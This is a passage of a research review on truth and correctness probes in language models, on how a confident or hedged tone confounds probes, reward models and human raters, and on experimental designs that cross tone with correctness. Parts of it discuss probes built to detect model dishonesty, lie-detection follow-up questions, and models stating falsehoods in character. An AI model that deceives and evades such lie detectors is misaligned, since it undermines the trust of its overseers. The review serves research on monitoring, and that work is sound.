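Compliance with instructions misled the probes most. The probe trained on pairs of chat replies scored 0.032, meaning it ranked a wrong number in the right format above a correct number in the wrong format about 97% of the time. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception had ranked true and false answers backwards on the original data. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that because developers train models to be honest, a dishonest answer is also a kind of disobedience, so a probe trained to detect dishonesty may learn to detect disobedience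 instead.

The likelihood and compliance tests don't perfectly isolate the properties they target. Models usually follow formatting instructions, so an answer in the wrong format is also improbable. But low probability can't fully explain the compliance results, because the probe trained on simple facts in chat format scored 1.000 on likelihood and only 0.105 on compliance. The likelihood test may also be too easy, since the quiz prints the correct answer beside each question and a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches it.

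Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also caution that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Their paper, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, uses these probes to study what models "believe" while playing a role.

Probes built from answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" did badly even without the special tests. Wen and colleagues found them little better than chance at detecting ordinary flawed programs. On Llama's answers in and out of character, one such probe scored 0.549 with the original prompts and 0.325 with the shared prompt.

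### The probe that passed

Von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe's training data so that truth and obedience would conflict. They trained it on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, as with the chat-format probe, and added statements about chemical symbols and questions whose system prompt required the wrong answer. For "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", the system prompt instructed the model to always answer "No". The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The models assigned more than 99% probability to the obedient wrong answer, so truth conflicted with likelihood as well as obedience in these examples.

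Adding these examples to the chat-format probe's own topics, without the chemical symbols, raised its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and its score with the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The compliance result is unsurprising, because the training examples targeted that weakness. The improvement on the characters is stronger evidence, although a character prompt, like an order to answer wrongly, makes a false answer the expected one.

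In the two Gemma models, the new probe's average AUROC never fell below 0.90, but its scores varied by character. The lowest, in Gemma 3 with the shared prompt, was 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may not cleanly separate facts about well-documented fictional worlds from facts about the real one.

The Gemma 4 results also gave reason to doubt the tests themselves. The "Did you lie?" probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), adds that question after an answer and reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". On Gemma 4, it scored 1.000 for both likelihood and persona belief, 0.990 for compliance, and 1.000 on the original character data. When both answers came after the character prompt, its score fell to 0.171.

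Passing all three tests therefore didn't show that the probe had learned truth. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. One may be that the model answers the follow-up question in character, which they didn't test. A model playing a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might well reply "yes" to "Did you lie?". The Nora test might not reveal this, because its prompt doesn't ask the model to defend her belief.

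### Tone remains untested

None of the three special datasets varies tone. The answers are "Yes" or "No", a fixed sentence in which only the number changes, or a number in brackets, and none contains a hedge or an emphatic phrase. The failures show that truth probes can confuse truth with something that often accompanies it, but not that a confident tone causes this confusion.

Tone may vary in the character data, but the researchers didn't measure it. Many prompts call the character "staunch" or "dogmatic", and some falsehoods begin with phrases such as "It's obvious that". The assistant's true answers can sound just as certain, with references to overwhelming evidence. The researchers told an AI judge to reject hedged pairs, so the data probably contains too few hedges to show how a probe responds to them.

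No published experiment appears to vary hedging or assertiveness while holding truth fixed and measuring a truth probe's response. *AfriSyCo* (2026) comes close, but it measures models' answers rather than their activations. Framing a claim assertively shifted the answers by about 29 percentage points, with little sign that the effect was larger for false claims than for true ones. One guess is that activations behave similarly, so assertive wording could move a probe's score whether or not the claim is true.

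Indirect evidence also comes from research on style. Jayabahu cites Kumar (2026), who attributes some failures of deception probes to narrow training data and fixes them by adding text in other styles. But style includes much more than tone, and a deceptive answer isn't the same as a mistaken one.

### Changing the wording

The closest direct evidence on wording comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took true and false statements and tried to change the wording without changing the meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and switched the true/false labels to match.

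The researchers trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing the old ones. An old probe might fail on new wording even though the truth is still readable along another direction. If a new probe also fails, truth has become harder to read by that method.

On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as alterations made the text less probable to the model. Most of the ten models showed a similar decline. It also occurred on harder questions and when researchers asked the model for a verdict instead of using a probe. The decline was about as steep on questions the model normally answered correctly, so knowing an answer didn't make the internal signal less sensitive to unusual wording.

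Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the models' training data. Two of the results complicate this account. Translation made the probes perform much worse without making the text measurably less probable, while negation had little effect on probe performance or the text's probability. Typos may also remove information, because a misspelled name is harder to recognise.

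It isn't clear what this implies for hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" is ordinary English, so it may cause much less trouble than Yoda's word order. The tests left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that keep the meaning but differ enough from familiar text. They also measured how well true and false statements separate when all the statements are changed in the same way. A tone confound arises when hedges are more common among either the true or the false statements, and a probe that passes these tests could still fail under that condition.

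### The model's own answer as a companion

A model's judgement of its own answer usually agrees with the facts, so a correctness probe might learn that judgement instead of correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the two disagree. Lu had four models answer each maths problem and each question about film actors eight times, then selected one right and one wrong answer for each question. In a separate prompt, each model judged whether its answer was correct, and Lu kept only the confident judgements.

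Lu's key comparison was between right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that tracks truth should rank the rejected right answers higher. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested it on the other. For all four models, whichever subject the probe was fitted on, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

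This shows that a correctness probe can rate a model's mistakes as correct, but it doesn't show that the probe has learned something unrelated to truth. Any fallible estimate of correctness will do badly on cases where similar evidence led the model to a wrong answer. In either case, the practical problem is that the probe is least reliable on errors the model would defend.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested whether a probe's score could rise when nothing had made an answer more likely to be right. Tran trained a logistic regression to predict from a model's activations whether its first answer was correct, then froze the weights. In a follow-up message that contained no new facts, Tran asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong.

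On 81 of the test items, Qwen2.5 7B gave a wrong answer both times, yet the probe's estimated chance that the answer was right rose by an average of 0.38. The estimate also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. A truth probe should produce those last two results, but its estimate should not rise when the answer stays wrong. Tran argues that the probe was tracking the answer the model kept rather than the truth.

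The size of the rise is partly misleading, because Tran first tested the probe on questions from its own training set. The probe had learned these almost perfectly, which pushed the scores of wrong answers so close to 0 that nearly any disturbance to the activations would raise those scores. This could explain why the pattern appeared in all 24 initial combinations of model and dataset.

On questions the probe had not seen, the average rise in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.32, and probes trained on shuffled labels never matched it. Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20. But the result did not replicate in four other models. In Qwen2 7B, the rise was only 0.07 and could have been due to chance. In Mistral 7B and Phi-4, the score fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by 0.10 after the request to answer again but rose by 0.12 after a message that agreed with the model. Tran's result is therefore evidence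 about Qwen2.5 7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B.

In a separate measurement on Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC of probes on unseen questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after a user argued for a wrong answer. The AUROC of the probability the model gave to "true" when judging its own answer stayed at 0.86. A probe that works on first answers may therefore become less reliable once a user pushes back.

### Finding errors among confident answers

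A correctness probe that only measured the model's confidence couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones given with equal confidence. Suppose a model is asked 100 geography questions several times each. It names the same city every time a question is repeated, and 80 of its 100 answers are right. Agreement among the replies is the same for every question, so it can't rank the right answers above the wrong ones, which means its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe that scores higher on these questions must be using something other than that agreement.

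*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found little of this additional information when it compared probes with the answer probabilities of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate, mainly because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three question sets. They were more common on the third, a set of true and false claims, but the probes also made many errors there.

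Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found stronger evidence using questions about company accounts. Three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters read part of a financial filing and calculated a figure from it. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. The table shows how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones within this group:

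| Model | Best single output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probes also beat a classifier that combined two output signals, the probabilities of the generated tokens and the model's own true-or-false assessment. Of Qwen3's confident answers, 23% were wrong overall, compared with 79% of the 5% that the probe ranked as most likely to be wrong. The probes were especially good at detecting answers with the wrong sign, such as a loss reported as a gain, which the classifier barely detected.

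This is good evidence that a probe can do more than repeat a model's output confidence. But most of its success came before the model wrote anything, so much of the signal may reflect which questions are difficult. A probe on an untrained network with random weights still had an AUROC of about 0.63 on a sample of all answers. It could get this from surface features of the text, so 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them from one set of financial questions to the other. On the smaller set, their advantage among confident answers was clearly above zero for only one of the three models.

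Answers that match all eight new attempts can also differ in confidence. If each attempt has a 90% chance of matching the original answer, all eight will match 43% of the time, and if the chance is 99%, all eight will match 92% of the time. Both kinds of answer can end up in the confident group, and a probe may detect the difference between them. Wang partly addressed this by removing everything that a linear model could predict from the measures of confidence. The probe's score still correlated with correctness, at 0.23 to 0.38.

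In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal disappears after controlling for the model's confidence. The probes predicted loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. In GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after controlling for the model's top probability and the overall size of its activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average, and they left almost none in some models.

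Next-word loss isn't the same as factual error, but Carmichael also tested the probes on question answering. When the probes flagged 20% of answers, they caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor of output confidence had missed. Flagging 20% of answers at random would be expected to catch one in five, so this result is hard to count in the probes' favour without a comparison at the same rate. Wang's results are the better evidence that probes can find confident errors.

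Neither study matched answers on tone. A model could reply "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" eight times out of eight, which Wang's measure would count as full confidence despite the hedge. It could also name eight different cities without hedging. Answers matched on agreement or token probability can therefore still differ in wording, and a probe could use those differences to find errors.

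Wang's main probe averaged activations over the whole response, including the working, where a model might express doubt before giving a number. Wang checked for replies that said the filing didn't contain the figure, which made up 4% to 11% of the confident errors. Leaving them out changed the probe's advantage by only about 0.01, but the check didn't cover milder hedges in the working.

The probe that ran before the model wrote its answer had no hedges to detect, but it could still have responded to tone, since Ji and colleagues found their tone direction at the last token of the question.

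## How can a study separate the effect of tone from the effect of correctness?

The most reliable way to separate tone from correctness is to make them vary independently and look at every combination. An invented example shows why a single accuracy score isn't enough. A test set has 200 right answers, of which 160 sound sure, and 200 wrong answers, of which 60 sound sure. Three graders mark each answer as right or wrong. One goes only by tone. Another ignores tone and judges 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones correctly. The last one knows the truth about half of the answers of every kind and goes by tone on the rest. The table shows their accuracy on this set, on one where half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones sound sure, and on one where 60 right answers and 160 wrong ones do:

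| Grader | Original set | Tone balanced | Tone reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Knowledge only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Mixed | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% |

On the original set, the tone-only grader looks as good as the one that ignores tone, and the mixed grader looks best. Balancing the tone exposes the tone-only grader but doesn't distinguish the other two. The share of answers that each grader accepts in each group does:

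| Grader | Right, sure | Right, doubtful | Wrong, sure | Wrong, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge only | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Mixed | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A confident tone and a correct answer each raise the mixed grader's acceptance rate by 50 points. For the knowledge-only grader, correctness has the same effect and tone has none. It helps to measure the effect of tone separately for right and wrong answers, because a grader that marked hedged answers down when they were right and up when they were wrong could show an average tone effect of zero while responding to tone on every answer.

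Researchers could calculate these shares from the 400 answers without changing any of them. But only 40 of the right answers sound doubtful, so an acceptance rate near 50% in that group has a margin of error of about 15 points. The groups may also differ in more than tone, because a model probably hedges its right answers more often on hard questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the tone of the answers themselves.

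### Measuring tone

Every method needs a measure of tone, at least to check that the "doubtful" answers sound doubtful to readers. The most direct measure is a human rating. Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 coders rate 800 texts from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 10, for language that leaves no room for doubt. The texts included newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific findings and arguments written by language models. Each coder's ratings correlated with the average rating at between 0.50 and 0.81, so people broadly agree about tone, but one reader's rating is noisy.

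Counting hedges from a list takes less work and is easy to repeat. But the count doesn't show whose doubt a "might" expresses, and it gives the same score to a bare statement and to a forceful one that uses no listed word. Trained scoring models can take context into account. Ghafouri and colleagues compared several, including one built on a word list and one that other researchers had trained on scientific writing. In their first round of tests, a version of GPT-4o trained on the coders' ratings did best, with less than half the squared error of the earlier methods.

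Their scorers did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers trained them on four of the five sources and tested them on the fifth, the average error was 1.08 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. These errors are standardised, which usually means the human ratings have a variance of 1. If so, a scorer that gave every text the average rating would have an error of about 1. Researchers studying medical answers, for example, would therefore need some human ratings of those answers before they could trust such a scorer.

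Ghafouri and colleagues also checked the GPT-4o scorer against 467 survey respondents. They took GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts on political claims and had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each. The scorer's results correlated at 0.55 with the respondents' ratings and at only 0.064 with the model's "internal certainty". Part of the 0.55 comes from the deliberate differences between the three versions. The correlation with respondents' ratings was 0.40 among the originals, 0.35 among the more assertive versions and only 0.04 among the less assertive ones. The scorer could help confirm that a rewrite had changed the tone, but it couldn't rank the less assertive versions by how doubtful they sounded to people.

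The correlation of 0.064 is weak evidence about how models normally express themselves. The certainty score, which measures stated confidence, presumably stayed the same when the researchers changed an explanation's tone, and that alone would push the correlation towards zero. The correlation was 0.15 among the original explanations, and the earlier rank correlation of 0.3 also comes from explanations with unaltered tone.

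A language model can also score tone from written instructions, without special training. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash examples of hedged language with scores from 0 to 1, based on earlier studies of how decisive people find such phrases. On short answers, its scores correlated at 0.88 with averaged human ratings. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.55, because the texts were different and longer explanations are harder to score.

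An AI scorer may detect which answers are wrong, and this could affect its scores for tone. Researchers can guard against this by hiding the answer, so that the scorer reads "I'm fairly sure it's [answer]" whether the response named Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. They can also read some of the texts to find scores that seem wrong. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, an explanation that begins "Donald Trump did indeed suggest" has an assertiveness score of 0.

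A model's confidence in its answer is harder to measure than its tone. Gani and colleagues estimated this confidence in three ways as models worked through problems. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, had an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its estimated confidence was 0.82 by a method that used activations, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by agreement among repeated samples. The model therefore sounded slightly or much less sure than it was, depending on the estimate. But it got only 11% of the questions right, so it sounded far too sure for its accuracy. A study of tone and correctness can avoid choosing among these estimates by using questions with an answer key.

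### Rewriting the same answer

The strongest evidence about graders comes from giving them the same answer in different tones. The simplest way to do this is to put a fixed phrase before the answer, as Fein and colleagues did, so that its content stays identical.

Having a language model rewrite the whole answer gives more natural wording but less control over what changes. When asked to make "The answer is Sydney" sound certain, the model might also correct the city, add a reason or tidy the grammar. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) studies this kind of side effect, in which asking for one style changes another.

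Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a remedy for such side effects in tests of reward models, which is to rewrite the answer twice. Suppose a reward model gives a plain answer with several typos a score of 5. Fixing the typos is worth 2 points, and a hedge costs 1. GPT-4o tends to fix typos even when told to change nothing else, so these are the scores:

| Version | Score |
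|---|---|
| Original plain answer, with typos | 5 |
| Hedged rewrite, typos fixed | 6 |
| Hedged rewrite turned back into a plain answer | 7 |

Comparing the original with the hedged rewrite suggests that hedging adds a point. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true cost of 1 point, because neither has typos. If R is the reward model's score, the estimated effect of a hedge on an answer that started out plain is

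R(hedged rewrite) − R(hedged rewrite turned back to plain)

If an answer started out hedged, the first rewrite removes the hedging and the second restores it. The effect of hedging is the second rewrite's score minus the first's. A study can usefully average this effect separately for answers that started out hedged and those that started out plain. The two averages can differ, because adding doubt to an answer that a model gave plainly is a different intervention from removing doubt from one that it hedged.

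To test the method, Reber and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of a film review beginning with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the review with only the first rewrite would therefore suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

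The choice of method also changed the results for real reward models, with simple averages showing much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites. The researchers suggest that some of the bias towards long answers that others have reported may come from how they measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change. The second is that these side effects add to the reward separately, so that fixing a typo raises the reward by the same amount in a hedged answer as in a plain one. They tested sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not confident tone, which may well break the first assumption. A rewriter may add a supporting detail when making an answer sound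 sure and remove one when making it sound doubtful. If the last rewrite in the table gained a detail that raised its score by half a point, it would score 7.5, and the hedge would seem to lower the score by 1.5 points instead of 1.

A second rewrite therefore can't replace a check of the content. Researchers can list the factual claims in each version and discard any pair in which the lists differ. To keep the lengths equal, they can replace the hedge with a neutral opening. Without such checks, an apparent effect of tone may be due to missing information, as it could be for the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

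### Adjusting for style

Researchers often have to work with answers that people have already compared. In that case, they can adjust for style in the analysis. The best-known example is the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a strength β for each chatbot from people's votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control", which adds style features to the formula:

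P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. The first version had four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as 0.33, while 520 against 500 counts as 0.02.

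Fitting the models' strengths and the style weights together gives rankings that partly discount style. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

None of these features measures how sure an answer sounds. In a 2025 extension, Arena added the number of emojis and the answer's "sentiment", meaning its emotional warmth. The scale runs from angry or sarcastic to enthusiastic, with calm, factual writing in the middle, so a plain "Sydney" and a hedged one could both count as neutral. Arena has logged every change to its method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no feature for hedging or assertiveness up to 26 October 2026. The two features added in May 2026 correct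 for an answer's position on the screen and for the advantage a model has when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model by the same company. Scale AI's competing leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

Leaving tone out could affect the rankings, since Movva and colleagues found a 21-point penalty for cautious framing in Chatbot Arena votes. A tone scorer could easily supply another z, but the result would be hard to interpret.

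Suppose voters care only about correctness, and chatbot A wins 60% of its comparisons with chatbot B because it is right more often. Both chatbots tend to sound sure when they are right, so answers that sound sure win more often, and the regression gives tone a weight of 0.8. If A sounds surer in 60% of the comparisons and B does in 20%, the average tone difference is 0.4. Adjusting for tone then subtracts about 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from A's strength advantage, which lowers its predicted win rate from 60% to about 52% when tone is equal. A loses most of its lead even though no voter responded to tone, because sounding sure was correlated with being right.

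Li and colleagues give a similar warning about length. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and their regression can't separate the effects of the two on the answer's appeal. Adding a label for correctness helps only as far as the label is accurate. The regression also needs examples of every combination of tone and correctness. If the data contain no hedged right answers, its estimate for such answers depends entirely on the assumption that hedging has the same effect on right and wrong answers.

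The weights may not apply to other uses either. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its main search leaderboard for style because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena publishes rankings with and without the adjustment for text, images, search and documents, which at least lets readers see how much the adjustment changes the rankings.

### Training and testing probes on crossed answers

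A probe study can do the equivalent of a controlled rewrite by training on matched answers. Each question appears with a right and a wrong answer, and each answer appears in a confident and a doubtful version, so tone gives the probe no information about the label.

In the earlier toy example, with truth numbers of ±1 and tone numbers of ±3, the difference of means was (2, 3), which put more weight on tone than on truth. With matched answers, the right ones average (1, 0) and the wrong ones average (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which puts no weight on tone.

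Keeping the versions of each question together also lets researchers subtract the activation for "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" from the activation for the same sentence with "Canberra", then average these differences over many questions. The hedge and the difficulty of the question are the same in both versions. The method doesn't remove confounds in the answers themselves, such as their probability, which was one of the confounds in von Klinski and colleagues' tests of truth probes. Balancing one hedge also doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore others.

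A separate set of questions with the tone reversed can show what an existing probe has learned. AUROC on the original data can hide the problem. The toy probe with weights (2, 3) gives these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain right | 11 |
| Plain wrong | 7 |
| Hedged right | −7 |
| Hedged wrong | −11 |

On the invented set of 400 answers, this probe has an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC falls to 0.75 when tone is balanced and to 0.44 when tone is reversed. The probe always ranks a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one, but it ranks every other right-wrong pair correctly. Its first score is high because only 6% of the pairs in the original set compare a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one. Researchers who report results for those pairs separately can find the fault even in data where such pairs are rare.

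A low score on the reversed set shows that the probe relies on tone or something linked to it, but the activations may still contain information about truth, as Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals showed. To check whether they do, researchers can train a second probe on balanced answers and test both probes on the same questions. They should also use different hedges for training and testing, because a probe that has learned to ignore "I'm not sure, but" may still respond to "my best guess is".

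### Erasing tone from activations

Another approach is to remove tone from the activations before fitting or using a probe. Fein and colleagues' correction for reward models is a simple case, which removes a single direction. If t is a truth direction of length 1, p is a tone direction of length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, removing tone leaves

t′ = t − 0.6p

If p = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, and removing the part of t that lies along p leaves t′ = (0, 0.8). The length of t′ is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the average gap between right and wrong activations along this direction is 20% smaller. With a cosine of 0.9, only 0.44 of the length would remain.

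How much removing the tone direction hurts a truth probe depends on the noise along the remaining direction and on whether the truth and tone directions really overlap. In the toy example, the truth and tone numbers are separate, so the actual directions are at right angles. But if researchers estimate both directions from the unbalanced answers, their cosine is 0.91, only because plain answers are more often right. Removing the estimated tone direction leaves 0.41 of the length of the estimated truth direction. What remains is (1.45, −0.24), which puts most of its weight on truth and ranks all the right answers above all the wrong ones. The probe improved because most of what it lost was tone, but the remaining length alone doesn't show whether an erasure removed mostly tone or real information about truth.

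Tone may also extend beyond a single direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes several, one at a time. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell hedged answers from plain ones, remove the direction it uses, and train another on what is left. They stop when a new classifier can do no better than guess. Each round removes another dimension, which may also carry information about truth. The proof in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* implies that a classifier trained to detect tone can put weight on truth if the two are correlated in its training data.

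LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the change in one step. A linear classifier can use tone only if hedged and plain answers have different average activations, so LEACE makes the averages equal. Of all the linear adjustments that do this, it finds the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. Unlike orthogonal projection, LEACE accounts for how the numbers in the activations vary together. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict tone on the data used for the calculation better than one that gives every answer the same prediction.

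This guarantee doesn't cover new answers with different hedges, and a nonlinear neural network may still be able to detect tone. LEACE can also harm a truth probe if the data are unbalanced. When right answers are usually plain, truth helps to predict tone, so LEACE has to alter the information about truth to keep its guarantee. In the extreme case where every right answer is plain and every wrong one is hedged, removing all linear information about tone removes all linear information about truth.

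Estimating the tone direction on matched answers avoids that problem. In the toy example, this gives a direction of (0, 1), and removing it does not change the truth number. But researchers who have matched answers can usually train the probe on them directly, so they have less need for erasure. Erasure is most useful when they must keep an existing probe or reward model and can collect only a small matched set. They should then compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions, because disturbing the activations can have effects of its own, as Ji and colleagues found when steering.

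### One test for raters, reward models and probes

No published experiment appears to have given human raters, a reward model and a truth probe the same set of answers with tone and correctness crossed. A study could do so with short factual questions that each have a known correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The wrong answers should include mistakes a model actually made, not only ones researchers invented.

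A study could present each right and wrong answer in four versions: bare, with a neutral opening, with a hedge and with an emphatic phrase. The openings would be about the same length, and each tone would have several phrasings. One group of readers would rate how sure each version sounds with the answer hidden. Another would confirm that the versions make the same factual claim. Researchers would finish both checks before any grading, so that they couldn't drop inconvenient versions after seeing the results.

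Each rater would see one version of each question, chosen at random, and estimate the chance that the answer is right. Seeing several versions would reveal the purpose of the study. A separate group would choose between pairs of answers, to measure preference. Both groups would say beforehand whether they knew the answer, and some raters would have time and permission to look it up. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two acceptance rates near 50% takes roughly 400 judgements per version, or about 3,200 for all eight. The real number would be higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same question aren't independent.

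The reward model and two probes on its activations would score every version. One probe would be trained on ordinary answers and the other on matched answers to different questions. The probes would show whether the activations contain information about correctness that the reward model's score doesn't reflect. Repeating the test on a chatbot's activations would show whether the result is specific to reward models.

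Researchers could then use one measure for raters, reward model and probes, which is how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one in each combination of tones. Three idealised graders would produce these results, with ties counting as half:

| Comparison | Tone only | Correctness only | Both, but mostly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right against plain wrong | 50% | 100% | 100% |
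| Hedged right against hedged wrong | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain right against hedged wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hedged right against plain wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The emphatic versions would show whether strong wording is rewarded more than a bare statement. The neutral openings would show how much of any penalty for hedging comes from the extra words.

If raters and the reward model made the same errors on the same questions, the model may have learned those errors from people, but it could also have learned them elsewhere. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a reward model on raters' choices, one using pairs in which the right answer usually sounds more confident and the other using pairs in which tone is balanced. If the first copy penalised hedges more on new questions, the difference would come from the training pairs. They could then fit the same kind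 of probe to both copies to see whether that training had also made correctness harder to read from the activations, or had changed only the score.

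## Should graders ignore confidence, or should models sound only as sure as they should be?

There are two ways to keep graders from favoring confident errors. One is to make graders ignore tone, so that "The answer is Canberra" earns the same score with or without a hedge. The other is to make tone informative, so that a model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong and readers can usually trust its confident answers. Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from a reward model, after which hedges barely affected its scores. But the ranking they recommend does depend on tone, because it places a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

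Having graders ignore confidence conflicts with getting models to sound only as sure as they should be. A grader that ignores tone gives a model no reason to hedge its doubtful answers. It also discards evidence if the model's tone tracks correctness.

### Confidence as evidence

Psychologists have studied how people use confidence as evidence by asking them to judge witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how people judge a witness who turns out to be wrong about something. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, saying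 that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony did not contain the error, but less credible when it did. A prosecution witness who admitted uncertainty before making the error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

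In the other experiment, 103 participants compared a confident witness and an uncertain one who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants initially believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

The first experiment had only about 12 students per version, but the second found the same reversal with a different story and design. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about a speaker, but stop relying on it alone once they have evidence of the speaker's calibration. This goes beyond Price and Stone's simple confidence heuristic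 and suggests that trusting a confident speaker can be a sensible default.

Confidence is a useful guide to accuracy only when it was formed under good conditions. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on eyewitnesses and found that confidence at the first identification is informative if the police test the witness properly. They also describe how bad practice can make confidence misleading. If a witness hesitantly picks someone from a line-up and an officer says the choice was clearly right, the witness can become surer the next time someone asks. By the trial, the jury can hear an honest but mistaken identification made with high confidence. Training a chatbot on a reward model that favours confidence may have a similar effect, because it raises the chatbot's apparent confidence without adding any evidence.

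### A single answer has no track record

The participants in these experiments could discount the confident witness because someone showed them an error. Chatbot users often see only one answer on a subject they don't know, so they have no track record to compare with its tone. They may also miss errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study mostly did. According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, such readers will fall back on confidence.

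Using a track record also takes some skill. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence poorly predicted their accuracy.

Developers can check a model's wording more easily than readers can, because they can compare it with thousands of known answers. But wording that is reliable on average may not be reliable for a particular question. In Liu and Cohan's study, the same hedge reflected different amounts of answer evidence on different datasets, so a reader who had learned what "I think" means in a model's history answers could misread it in its medical answers.

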